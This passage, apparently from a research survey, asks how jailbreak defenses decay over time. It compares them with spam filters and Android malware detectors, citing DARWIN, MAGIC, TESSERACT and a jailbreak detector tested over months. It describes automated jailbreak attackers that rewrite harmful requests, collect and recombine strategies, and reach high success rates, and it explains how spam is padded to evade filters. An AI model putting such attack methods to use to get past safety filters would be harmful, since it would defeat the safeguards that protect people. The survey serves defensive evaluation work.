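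The most likely cause is the reward, which counts only success. Successful attacks tend to resemble each other. In all 72 updates that Tava checked from three earlier runs, they were less diverse than the full set of attacks. Early in training, attacks that most resembled a previous success were 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than others. Rewarding success therefore pushes the attacker toward a few patterns, and nothing in the reward counteracts this. Tava didn't test a reward for diversity, so this explanation remains unproven.

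Each arm ran only once, and chance differences between runs can be large. The co-trained and frozen-defender arms had identical settings until the first defender update, yet their diversity already differed by 0.16 by then. Attacks also grew longer during training, which accounts for part of the measured loss. The learning defender was weak, and late in training 57 to 65 percent of attacks still succeeded against its current version. A defender that learned faster might have forced the attacker to keep changing.

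An attacker that has narrowed this much also tests the defense poorly. Its attacks are new texts, but most follow one pattern, so a low success rate might only mean that the defense blocks that pattern.

### Robustness against new attackers

A defender can overfit to the attacker it trained against, just as a filter can overfit to a list of known attacks. The narrower the training attacker's range, the more attacks remain for a new attacker to find. The training attacker may also have been weak, and a defender can beat a weak attacker every time without becoming hard to break.

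MAGIC, a jailbreak method from 2026, alternately trains a small attacker that rewrites harmful requests and a defender that answers them. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the defenders released by MAGIC's developers and by Lifelong Safety Alignment, an earlier project that also trains the two sides against each other. The *DARWIN* attacker had a success rate above 92 percent against each defender. Qi and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they tested the situation that matters, in which a released defender faces an unfamiliar adaptive attacker.

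MAGIC's attacker was weaker than DARWIN's. With the same limit of 60 queries per request, MAGIC's attacker succeeded on 36.2 percent of HarmBench requests against Claude Sonnet 4.6, while DARWIN's succeeded on 78.2 percent. Against GPT-5.5, the rates were 73.5 and 93.7 percent. OpenAI had used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red to train every production model since GPT-5.2, including GPT-5.5. That work focused on prompt injection, so the high jailbreak rate shows that robustness to injections can't be taken as robustness to jailbreaks, not that the work failed.

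DARWIN avoids some of the forgetting by storing its attack strategies in a list. The attacker collects strategies from public sources, combines and alters them, and keeps those that work on a test model. When an attack fails, the attacker uses the feedback to choose what to try next. The defender is a filter that trains on these attacks and on harmless requests disguised in the same ways. On a set of borderline but harmless requests, the filter let 80 percent through, compared with 25 percent when Qi and colleagues trained it without any harmless examples.

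They also measured how much adapting the attacks to the filter helped. A filter trained on a fixed set of attacks, written by the final attacker using all 200 of its strategies, caught an average of 89.6 percent of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks. A filter trained on attacks that adapted to it during training caught 95.0 percent, missing about half as many. However, both averages come from benchmarks that are themselves fixed sets.

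In a time-shift test within DARWIN, later filters resisted earlier attackers better, and later attackers did better against earlier filters. The attacker with 150 strategies, for example, succeeded 84 percent of the time against the filter trained when there were only 50.

The most informative test used families of attacks that Qi and colleagues had kept out of training. The success rate of these attacks fell from 54 to 26 percent as the training attacker's list of strategies grew from 50 to 200. It was 49 percent against a filter whose training attacker stayed at 50 strategies, and 38 percent against one whose training attacker's list grew without feedback from the filter. Training against an improving attacker therefore helped against unfamiliar attacks, but about a quarter of them still succeeded.

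## How spam filters and spammers changed each other

Spammers and the people who write spam filters have competed since the 1990s with money at stake, and archives preserve the spam and old versions of the filters. The record shows that individual filters became less effective over time while email as a whole stayed usable. Whether jailbreak defenses can do as well depends partly on whether model providers have the same advantages as mail services.

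### Scoring a message by its words

Early filters used rules that people wrote after reading a lot of spam. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, found that a rule based on the word "click" caught 79.7 percent of the spam in one collection and wrongly blocked 1.2 percent of the legitimate mail. But the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail. After six months of writing rules, Graham used a program to identify words that signaled spam, based on about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones.

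For each word, the program estimates the probability p that an email containing it is spam. Leaving out a cap for very common words, the formula is

p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G)

Here the word occurs b times in the B spam messages and g times in the G legitimate ones. Graham doubled g to make false positives less likely. A word that occurs 40 times in 4,000 spam messages and 10 times in 4,000 legitimate ones gets a p of 0.67. The program keeps p between 0.01 and 0.99 and assigns 0.4 to a word it has never seen.

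When a new message arrives, the filter takes the 15 words whose p is farthest from 0.5 and combines them:

P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / (p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅))

The filter marks a message as spam if P, the estimated probability that it is spam, is above 0.9. On Graham's own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate messages.

Padding a message with innocent words lowers P. The odds for separate words, p/(1 − p), multiply, so a word at 0.99 multiplies the odds of spam by 99 and a word at 0.01 divides them by 99. A message that has three words at 0.99 and is otherwise neutral has odds of 99³, or about 970,000 to 1. Adding two words at 0.01 lowers the odds to 99 to 1, so P is 0.99 and the filter still blocks the message. Adding a third makes the odds even, so P is 0.5 and the message gets through with its sales pitch unchanged.

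Adding random words won't get a spam past the filter. Graham points out in *Plan for Spam FAQ* that neutral words don't affect the score, so a spammer would have to remove the bad words too. Words with strongly innocent scores can help a spam through, but they differ from person to person. One spam got past Graham's filter because it happened to mention several programming languages and a friend's surname, words that would have been neutral to most people's filters. Graham therefore wanted every user to have a filter trained on their own mail, so that a spammer who had beaten one filter would know little about the next.

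Graham also asked how well spammers could do if they knew exactly how the filter worked, the test required under Kerckhoffs's rule. He guessed that they would have to make their messages look like the recipient's ordinary mail, and that such bland messages wouldn't sell much.

### A game between filter and spammer

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this question as a game in which the filter and the spammer each gain and lose points. The filter gains 1 point for each message it classifies correctly and loses 1 for each spam it lets through. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points for each legitimate message it blocks, depending on the version of the game. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam that gets through and, in the simplest version, loses 1 point for each word added to it.

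The spammer looks for the cheapest change that would get a blocked message x past the filter. If x′ is the changed message, W(x, x′) is the cost of the change and ΔU is the gain from getting through, the spammer sends x′ only if

W(x, x′) < ΔU

and otherwise sends x as it is. The filter's designer can work out the same thing. To judge an incoming message x′, the improved filter adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that such a spammer would have sent in this form:

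P(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would send as x′

A message with some suspicious words and just enough innocent ones to pass now looks suspicious because of that balance.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The ordinary filter was naive Bayes, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence, as Graham's filter did. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages got through when the filter lost 10 points for each legitimate message it blocked.

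| What the spammer did | Ordinary filter | Filter that anticipated the change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | Not tested |
| Added words, at a fixed cost per word | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, at a cost per letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replaced words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words to the spam raised the ordinary filter's miss rate from 19.5 to 100 percent, a static-to-adaptive gap of about 80 points. A filter that anticipated the change eliminated the gap, and neither filter blocked more than two legitimate messages.

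The second result depends on generous assumptions about what each player knows. Both players know each other's costs. The spammer knows every probability in the ordinary filter but assumes that nobody has anticipated tampering. The designer knows that the spammer will make the best possible change, and has training data that no spammer has touched. The designer therefore moves last and can calculate the spammer's move. The figure of 93 shows how much a correct forecast of the attack helps, but a spammer who expected the improved filter would behave differently.

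In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter perfectly, which they called unrealistic. They still found efficient ways for an attacker to learn enough to construct attacks against linear classifiers such as naive Bayes, which add up a weight for each feature.

The improved filter also has a weakness. It assumes that a spammer who could easily disguise a message always will, so it gives the undisguised version zero probability of being spam. Dalvi and colleagues mention that this reduces false positives, but by the same formula, a spammer who changed nothing would get through.

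When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds with the highest penalty for false positives, the filter's score alternated between two values instead of settling. Words that the simulated spammer used as padding soon became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. Once the filter stopped associating those words with spam, they became useful as padding again. This is a small version of the fluctuating selection seen in water fleas and their parasites, although the simulated spammer always treated its opponent as a plain naive Bayes filter.

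### Which tricks died out

Researchers have used SpamAssassin, a free filter with hundreds of rules, to study what real spammers did. Most rules detect one trick, such as a scrambled drug name, and each match adds to the message's score. Running the rules over archived spam shows when spammers used each trick.

In 2006, Pu and Webb tracked 495 of these rules through an archive averaging 38,889 spam messages a month. According to Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends*, 48 percent of the techniques died out, 13 percent persisted, and 39 percent varied too much to fit either pattern. Irwin and Friedman repeated the study with 169,274 spam messages that arrived between July 2003 and August 2007, and found that 51 percent died out, 31 percent persisted, and 18 percent varied.

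The agreement on about half is less impressive than it looks. Pu and Webb hadn't published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own, which counted a technique as extinct even if it was absent throughout. Some of the "extinct" techniques may therefore never have been common in their mail. Irwin and Friedman also used a newer version of SpamAssassin, which had kept only 383 of the older version's 795 rules.

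In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) also varied the age of the filter, which makes their study a time-shift test. They ran six releases of SpamAssassin, from 2002 to 2009, on 2,223,353 spam messages from 1998 to 2010. They turned off the rules that look up senders in outside databases, because old copies of those databases were often unavailable.

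The new rules in every SpamAssassin release except the newest matched less spam after the release date than before it. The January 2007 release matched more rules than any other release for over 65 percent of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30 percent of the spam from 2007. Some tricks almost vanished once SpamAssassin had a rule for them. One kind of invalid Outlook message ID fell from 23 to 1 percent of spam, and subject lines in capitals fell from 13 to 1 percent. Illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1 to 5 percent despite a rule against them.

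Guerra and colleagues conclude that spammers noticed when filters caught them and changed their methods. That is likely, but developers write rules for tricks that are common at the time, and a trick at its peak will usually become rarer with or without a new rule. Spammers also began to give up one group of tricks, which hid words with HTML code, at the end of 2003, before SpamAssassin released its rules against them in June 2004. Those rules can't have started the decline, though other filters may have.

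Old spam also never quite went away. In 2010 the newest release was the best match for about 60 percent of spam, and one of the older releases was better for the rest. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers were still using old bulk-mail software. They also sorted the archive into four groups by which releases caught each message:

- 41 percent was classic spam, which even the 2002 release caught more often than not.
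- 36 percent almost always escaped the releases of 2002 to 2004, but the releases of 2007 and 2009 caught at least 99 percent of it.
- 12 percent escaped nearly everything until the 2009 release, which caught all of it.
- 11 percent, mostly from before 2002, still escaped. The 2007 release caught a third of it and the 2009 release caught none.

Guerra and colleagues think that earlier filters had caught the last group, and that developers stopped covering it once it became rare. By 2010 it was increasing slightly. They warn that a filter built to follow a single evolving spammer may let old spam back in, and they suggest combining old and new filters.

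In a 2004 analysis of 2,500 spam messages, described by Guerra and colleagues, Sullivan called the volatility of spam a myth. A component that stayed the same over time captured 70 percent of the information, while a changing one captured 16 percent. This doesn't rule out rapid changes in spammers' tactics, since many individual tricks can come and go while most spam keeps the same general character.

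### Tests in time order

An ordinary test of a spam filter mixes old and new messages, so the filter can learn from spam that arrived after the messages it judges. Cormack and Lynam avoided this in *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation* by giving filters 49,086 messages in the order one person received them, from August 2003 to March 2004. After classifying each message, the filter received the correct label. Filters that used only the content could remove 98 percent of spam while losing 0.1 percent of legitimate mail.

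The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of public evaluations, used the same method in its spam track. *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2006) describes a test with nine teams and about 164,000 messages in four collections. The filter received the right answer immediately in one version of the test and after a delay averaging 500 to 1,000 messages in the other. The delay was included because people read their mail in batches.

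The error measure was the chance that the filter scores a random spam message as less spam-like than a random legitimate one. For the filter that did best overall, the delay raised this chance from 0.054 to 0.167 percent on the public English collection. On the private mail of two users, it rose from 0.036 to 0.065 percent and from 0.130 to 0.369 percent. A delay of only a few days therefore made these errors about two to three times as common, although the rates were still very low.

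The two users had also supplied mail for the previous year's test, which allowed a comparison over time. Cormack (2007) reports in *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* that the best and the median filter had both improved, that the new mail was no harder to classify, and that spammers hadn't defeated content filters.

In 2007 the track tried a much longer interruption. *TREC 2007 Public Corpus* (Cormack and Lynam, 2007) describes 75,419 messages that reached one server between April and July. In one test, filters received the correct labels for only the first 10,000. According to NIST, the US standards agency that runs TREC, the University of Waterloo's filters missed about 0.1 percent of the spam and blocked 0.6 to 0.9 percent of the legitimate mail, while the National University of Defense Technology's filters missed between 3.5 and 8.8 percent of the spam. A good filter could evidently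 go for weeks without new labels and still work.

These tests reverse the usual fault of a jailbreak benchmark. The filters could learn, but the attacks came from an archive. Spammers had written them to beat the filters of the day, not the ones being tested, so the tests are good evidence about ordinary spam. They can't show what would happen once a filter became popular enough for spammers to study.

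### Why most spam still fails

Spammers relied on sending messages in bulk, and filters made that less profitable. Graham put the response rate to spam at no more than 15 per million messages. If a filter stops 98 percent of the messages and people respond to the rest at the same rate, that falls to at most 0.3 per million sent, and the spammer has to send 50 times as many for the same income. Finn Brunton explains in an excerpt from his book *Spam*, published in Scientific American, that filtering also made ordinary sales language a liability, so spammers needed a much larger return from each message that got through.

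Some spammers responded by sending more. In Cormack's data, one user's spam grew by about 50 percent in roughly two years, and the other's tripled in one year. If spam triples and a filter still misses the same share of it, three times as much reaches the inbox.

Mail services can also judge the sender. In a Georgia Tech news release, the computer scientist Nick Feamster argued that content filters were losing because spammers could change their text more easily than anyone could build a filter. The way a message travels through the network is harder to change. In *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*, Ramachandran and Feamster looked for useful network-level signs of spam in 18 months of data covering more than 10 million spam messages. They examined which ranges of internet addresses sent the most spam and how long each sending machine stayed active.

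Guerra and colleagues recount that spammers adapted to this as well, moving from sending mail directly to using other people's badly secured servers, and then to networks of hijacked computers. In Irwin and Friedman's collection, 68,104 spam messages had passed a server that checked senders against blacklists. But a spammer who must get past checks on both the sender and the text needs new machines as well as new wording.

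Users supply the information that keeps spam filters current. Graham proposed a second delete button for spam, so that deleting a message as spam would also train the filter. The TREC results show how much quick feedback helps. A large mail service can collect this feedback from millions of people and use one person's report to protect everyone else.

A study by Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks found that AI generated more than 51 percent of spam (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*). For emails that impersonate a colleague or business partner to steal money, the share was about 14 percent in April 2025. Attackers used AI to remove typos and bad grammar and to compare different versions of a message. Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, said this isn't a great worry as long as the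 spam consists only of text (Shein, 2025, *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*).

These figures are shares of the spam sent, so they don't show whether AI helps more of it reach an inbox. When clumsy wording disappears, filters have one less signal to use. But fluent text doesn't improve a sender's reputation, and spammers could already change their wording easily.

### What a model provider has and lacks

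A company that runs its own chatbot can update a filter for all its users at once, as a mail service can. It may have more control than a mail service, because every jailbreak attempt has to pass through its servers under some account. It can keep records, limit or charge for queries, and suspend accounts. An account's history can serve as a sender reputation, but only if new accounts are hard to get. The company loses all of this control over a model when it releases the weights, because people can then run the model on their own machines.

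The biggest thing jailbreak defenses lack, compared with spam filters, is user reports. People who receive spam are its victims and have a good reason to report it, while a jailbreaker will keep quiet about a success. The provider has to find successful jailbreaks itself, using paid testers or automated judges that make mistakes, so it trains its filter later and on worse data. Prompt injection is closer to spam because the user is the victim, but the user may never see the injected text if only the agent reads it.

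Jailbreakers also get better feedback than spammers. They can see immediately from a chatbot's reply whether an attempt worked, while spammers learn very little when a message lands in a spam folder. Graham's idea of giving every user a different filter is hard to copy when millions of people share one model, because an attack that works from one account will probably work from another.

Spam and jailbreaks differ even more in their economics. A mail service can let 2 percent of spam through and still satisfy its users, because each message does little harm and the spammer needs millions of them. An attacker who wants dangerous instructions may need only one answer. Raising the cost per attempt should therefore work much better against people who need many jailbreaks, such as those running large fraud schemes, than against someone who needs only one.

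## How malware detectors lose accuracy over time

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing passwords or running up a phone bill. There are too many new programs to inspect by hand, so antivirus companies and researchers train classifiers to separate malware from harmless software, or goodware. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) cite published scores of up to 0.99 out of 1 for classifiers tested on Android apps, and argue that unrealistic tests commonly inflate such scores.

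Public archives hold millions of dated Android apps, so researchers can train a detector on apps from one year and test it on apps from later years. This gives them a decay curve, which plots the detector's accuracy against the time since it was last trained.

### How a random split leaks the future

Researchers usually tested detectors by cross-validation. They shuffled all their apps, divided them into ten parts, trained the detector on nine and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this until every part had been the test set. This method is sound when the data don't change over time, but new families of closely related malware keep appearing. If a dataset contains 200 samples of a family that first appeared in June 2016, a random split puts about 180 of them in the training set each time. The detector is then tested on close relatives of programs it was trained on, whereas a detector trained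 in May 2016 would have had no samples of that family to learn from.

Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a realistic test:

- Every app in the training set must be older than every app in the test set.
- Within each test period, the malware and the goodware must come from the same dates. Otherwise the detector can tell them apart by age, for example by checking for a recently added Android function.
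- The share of malware in the test set must match its share in real use. Estimates for Android ranged from 6 to 18.8 percent, and Pendlebury and colleagues settled on 10 percent.

The rule about proportions matters because of how researchers score detectors. The usual measure is F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged apps that really are malware) with recall R (the share of malware that the detector flags):

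F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A useless detector that flags every app has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of test apps that are malware. Its F1 is 0.95 if that share is 90 percent and 0.18 if it is 10 percent.

An unrealistic mix of malware and benign apps can hide almost all of the decay. The 0.99 came from a test of a detector called MaMaDroid in which 86 percent of the apps were malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained and tested MaMaDroid on 90 percent malware, it scored 0.97 with a random split and 0.96 with a split in time order. With 10 percent malware, the scores were 0.83 and 0.32.

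### Scores before and after the correction

For these tests, Pendlebury and colleagues took 129,728 apps dated 2014 to 2016 from AndroZoo, an archive that collects apps from Google Play and other stores. They labeled the apps using VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus engines. An app counted as malware if at least four engines flagged it and as goodware if none did, and they left out apps flagged by one to three. They trained each detector on the 2014 apps and tested it month by month on the 2015 and 2016 apps, without retraining.

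They tested MaMaDroid, which models the order in which an app calls Android's functions, and two detectors that share a different set of features. DREBIN looks for features such as permissions and web addresses, gives each one a weight and adds up the weights. The other, later called DeepDrebin, feeds the same features to a neural network.

To sum up each decay curve in one number, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced AUT, or area under time. It is the area under the curve, scaled so that a perfect detector scores 1:

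AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ [f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁)] / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

Here N is the number of test periods and f(xₖ) is the score, usually F1, in period k. Suppose a detector scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in four equally spaced periods. The averages of neighboring scores are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, which add up to 2.25, and dividing by 3 gives an AUT of 0.75. A detector that scored 0.75 in every period would have the same AUT, so you can't tell from AUT alone how fast a detector is getting worse.

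In the extended *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the study on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, leaving out MaMaDroid. The table gives the results of both studies on data with about 10 percent malware.

| Detector | Test period | F1, random split | AUT, time order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 2015–2016 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 2015–2016 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| DeepDrebin | 2015–2016 | Similar to DREBIN | 0.64 |
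| DREBIN | 2015–2018 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| DeepDrebin | 2015–2018 | 0.84 | 0.49 |

The correction also changed the ranking. MaMaDroid, which had the best published score of the three detectors, scored worst when they were tested in time order. DeepDrebin looked the most durable in the first study, but its lead disappeared over four years.

DREBIN's accuracy fell most in the early years. Its AUT dropped from 0.72 in the first year after training to 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the next two. Over the first two years, its recall fell while its precision stayed fairly stable, so it mainly missed more malware without raising many more false alarms.

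Other kinds of malware seem to change more slowly. Kan and colleagues measured an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months for a detector of Windows malware and 0.97 over ten weeks for one that checks PDF files, though ten weeks is too short to reveal much. The Windows score dropped in 2018, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Is It Overkill?* that the dataset's creators deliberately included harder-to-detect malware in that year's portion, so the decline doesn't only reflect malware changing over time.

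### What it costs to slow the decay

One remedy is to retrain the detector every month on all the latest apps, which requires someone to first determine which of them are malware. Active learning reduces this work by having people label only the apps the detector is least certain about. The detector can also reject an app, which means giving no verdict and leaving the app for a person to inspect.

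Kan and colleagues compared these remedies over the 48 months of their test:

| Remedy | Apps for people to check | DREBIN's AUT | DeepDrebin's AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.496 | 0.489 |
| Retrain monthly on the most uncertain 1% | 1,993 | 0.632 | 0.651 |
| Retrain monthly on the most uncertain 10% | 20,127 | 0.705 | 0.753 |
| Retrain monthly on the most uncertain 25% | 50,355 | 0.763 | 0.793 |
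| Retrain monthly on everything | 201,490 | 0.794 | 0.819 |
| Reject doubtful cases, no retraining | 29,391 (DREBIN) or 35,127 (DeepDrebin) | 0.537 | 0.613 |

Labeling 1 percent of the apps produced almost half the benefit of labeling all of them. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can check about 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, labeling the 1 percent would take 25 days of work spread over four years, while labeling everything would take almost seven years. However, active learning is vulnerable to a deliberate attacker, because nobody will be asked to check malware that the detector confidently classifies as harmless.

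The rejection method in the table is Transcendent, the successor to the 2017 system Transcend. Both compare a new app with known examples of the class the detector assigned it to, and calculate the share of those examples that fit the class no better than the new app does. If the detector labels an app goodware but only 2 in 100 known goodware apps fit as badly or worse, the share is 0.02. The detector withholds its verdict when the share falls below a threshold. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) describes choosing the threshold as a trade-off between the performance a company wants and the share of apps its analysts are willing to inspect.

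Rejection helped DeepDrebin much more than DREBIN. Over the first 24 months, it raised DeepDrebin's AUT from 0.636 to 0.779, about as much as labeling 25 percent of the apps did. Over the full 48 months, it raised DREBIN's AUT by only 0.04 but would have required people to inspect 29,391 apps. In the 2018 study, rejection lowered MaMaDroid's AUT from 0.317 to 0.280. Rejection works only if the detector can identify doubtful cases reasonably well.

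Changing the mix of training data requires no new labels, but it can add many false alarms. When Kan and colleagues raised the share of malware in DREBIN's training set from 10 to 55 percent, its AUT over 48 months rose slightly, from 0.496 to 0.505, while false alarms rose from 3,201 to 12,053.

Recent research mostly tries to make better use of fewer labels. *CITADEL* (2025) calls sustained labeling of Android malware impractical and combines a small number of labeled apps with many unlabeled ones. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) decides when to retrain by looking for changes in the incoming data, without measuring the detector's accuracy. This is useful because the true labels usually arrive late, as *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes. *Drift-Aware Explainable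 Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) lists MADAR, which retrains on a mixture of typical and unusual old samples, among the methods that reduce the resources needed to keep a detector current. Like a hall of fame in self-play, this archive of old samples should also help the detector keep recognizing old threats.

### Different datasets, different decay

A test can follow all three of *TESSERACT*'s rules and still give a misleading decay rate. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared APIGraph and Transcendent, two Android datasets that follow the rules and both cover 2014 to 2018. Transcendent has the same 259,230 apps that Kan and colleagues used. Chow's team trained five detectors on each year's apps and tested them on the next year's. DREBIN's average AUT was 0.88 on APIGraph and 0.72 on Transcendent, and the other four detectors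 showed gaps of a similar size.

One likely reason is that APIGraph counted an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus engines flagged it, while Transcendent required only four. Malware that 15 engines flag is probably easier for a new detector to catch too. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt APIGraph with a threshold of two engines, the best detector's AUT fell from 0.84 to 0.77.

APIGraph also took its goodware from Google Play and most of its malware from another collection, so a detector could do well by learning where apps came from. Chow and colleagues showed this in a separate experiment by training DREBIN on goodware from one source and malware from another. It scored an F1 of 0.90 on test apps gathered the same way, but 0.08 when they swapped the two sources in the test set.

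A detector's score also depends on the year it trained on, an effect that Chow and colleagues call temporal luck. On the Transcendent dataset, DREBIN's AUT for the following year was 0.71 when it trained on 2014 data, 0.75 on 2015, 0.63 on 2016 and 0.80 on 2017. Another detector, MalScan, beat DREBIN when both trained on 2017 data but lost the other three tests. Chow and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the average and standard deviation over several training years.

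Both *TESSERACT* studies dated apps by a timestamp in the app's code, which makes the dates uncertain. Attackers can change this timestamp, and Android's own development tools have removed it by default since 2016. Pendlebury and colleagues compared the timestamps of about 25,000 apps with VirusTotal's first-seen dates and found that they always matched. But an app's creation date doesn't show when people encountered it, and industry partners told Chow and colleagues that old malware still circulates years after it appeared. A strictly chronological test can leave out this older malware.

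Of the 42 Android datasets that Chow and colleagues surveyed, 40 broke at least three of their five recommendations. They also built a new dataset of Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023. They dated the apps by publication, used a threshold of two antivirus engines to label malware, and set the share of malware at 10 percent. The five detectors' average AUTs on this dataset ranged from 0.27 to 0.46, so malware detection is far from solved on recent apps. *McNdroid* (2026) has since introduced a much larger time-ordered benchmark, with 858,859 samples from 1,354 malware families.

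Two newer systems use AI agents to judge what an app does, and they seem to stay accurate for much longer. *Moirae* (2026) reports that its system's accuracy stayed between about 87 and 92 percent on apps from 2017 to 2021, with no training on older samples. The accuracy of an older detector, CL-Malware, fell from 92.46 to 61.50 percent over the same years. *MARD* (2026) reports that its system's F1 stayed above 84 percent throughout, but it puts CL-Malware's 2021 accuracy at 71.43 percent. That is about ten points higher than the *Moirae* figure for the same detector and year, which is another sign that decay rates depend on the test.

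Such comparisons may also favor the agents if they rely on a language model trained after 2021, because its training data may include descriptions of the malware in the test. The older detector, trained only on apps from 2011 to 2016, did not have this advantage. A fair test would use apps that appeared after the language model's training ended.

### What causes the decay

Changes in legitimate software seem to contribute little to detectors' loss of accuracy, although new features could confuse a detector even if malware stayed the same. In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023) studied the five largest malware families in the Transcendent dataset. They trained one detector on the first six months of apps. For each later month, they trained a second detector on those apps plus half of that month's, then tested both detectors on the other half. The second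 detector did much better in some months, but leaving the new legitimate apps out of its training made little difference.

New malware families mattered far more. One family, Dnotua, was absent from the first six months and later became very common. Adding early Dnotua samples to the original training set removed much of the decline. Dnotua hardly changed after it arrived, and a detector trained on its first six months caught 98.7 percent of later samples. The original detector had missed Dnotua because its training set contained no examples of it.

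Existing families can also change, though some change much more than others. A detector trained only on early samples of the Airpush family caught 51 percent of later ones, while one trained the same way on Revmob caught every later Revmob sample. Most Revmob samples were easy to recognize because the features that identified the family stayed the same. In *FARM* (2026), a classifier tested on newer variants of known families still named the right family 81.4 percent of the time, but some families had changed noticeably.

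A detector doesn't necessarily need new features to detect new malware. Chen and colleagues retrained a detector every month on apps from 2015 to 2021. One version kept the 20,000 features chosen in the first three months, and the other used features chosen again each month. The two did about equally well for all seven years, even though only about 2,100 of the original features still appeared in any app by the end. Retraining mostly needed to change how much weight the detector gave to the features it already had.

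Changes in the labels can also look like decay. Antivirus engines sometimes change their verdicts, so an app labeled as goodware today may be labeled as malware next year. Pendlebury and colleagues cite research that found verdicts settle after about a year, so they used apps old enough to have stable labels. A company that retrains every month can't wait that long and has to learn from provisional labels.

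Deliberate evasion is the hardest cause to establish. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, came closest by calculating how much each of DREBIN's features contributed to the decay:

δⱼ = wⱼ · mⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight DREBIN gives feature j, and mⱼ is the monthly change in the share of malware that has the feature. Positive weights indicate malware. A negative δⱼ means the feature is making malware look more harmless over time. For example, Google's web address had a weight of −0.437, and the share of malware containing it was rising by 0.049 a month, so its δ was −0.021.

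About 100 of the 465,608 features caused most of the decay. Some were signs of goodware that were becoming more common in malware, such as links to Google, YouTube and Facebook. Others were disappearing signs of malware, such as an encryption method that malware writers used to hide their code. Angioni and colleagues deduce that malware writers were disguising their apps.

They also limited the weights the detector could give these 100 features. The ordinary detector's recall fell from 76.4 percent to 28.8 percent by the sixteenth month. With the strictest limit, recall started lower, below 70 percent, but declined more slowly and mostly stayed between 50 and 60 percent.

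The pattern is consistent with deliberate disguise, but a new malware family that happens to contain links to Google would produce the same trend, as would a general shift in how people write apps. Angioni and colleagues acknowledge that they need more evidence about why these features caused the decay.

### Were attackers responding to the detector?

Most of the decline in DREBIN's and MaMaDroid's accuracy was probably a side effect of changes that malware writers made for other reasons, including to evade commercial antivirus products. The two were research detectors, so malware writers had little reason to study them. *DRMD* (2025) states the common view that goodware evolves naturally while malware adapts to evade detection. Although the record shows when malware changed, it seldom shows why.

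A malware detector can lose much of its accuracy in two years even if nobody is trying to beat that particular detector, and the same could happen to a jailbreak filter.

The record probably also understates deliberate evasion, because the labels come from antivirus engines. *TESSERACT* counted malware as goodware if no engine detected it, and excluded malware that only one to three engines detected. The malware that best evades detection is therefore the most likely to be missing from the malware samples.

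None of these decay rates can be used to estimate how quickly jailbreak defenses fail. Pendlebury and colleagues describe an attack aimed at the detector as an artificial worst case of drift, and they didn't test one. Chow and colleagues also left such attacks out of *Beyond the TESSERACT*. People try to beat a popular chatbot's filter, so it could fail much sooner than DREBIN did. It could also last longer if its developer retrains it quickly or if few people attack it.

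## How jailbreak defenses have held up after release

Researchers have no public archive of jailbreaks like the ones for spam and malware. The best record would be the traffic that AI companies see, but outsiders can't see it because of privacy rules. Researchers instead rely on one dated collection of jailbreaks, some timed attacks by experts, and a few public episodes, the best documented of which is the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

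### A detector trained on one month of jailbreaks

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, tested a jailbreak detector on data newer than its training data, as others had done with malware detectors. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated February to December 2023. They trained a small Llama model on the first month's data, then ran it unchanged on the next nine months. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the detector missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent by the end. This loss is small by the standards of malware detection, but the miss rate still rose about 27-fold.

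Weekly retraining removed most of the loss, and nobody had to label any new data. Each week the detector classified the new queries, and Piet and colleagues retrained it as if all its answers were correct. Over the whole period, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4.2 percent to 0.3 percent, the same as when people supplied every label. (The 4.2 percent has a margin of error of 2 points.)

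A detector can improve by learning from its own answers if jailbreaks change gradually. It recognizes a new version by the parts that haven't changed, and it learns the new parts by training on that version, which helps it recognize the next one.

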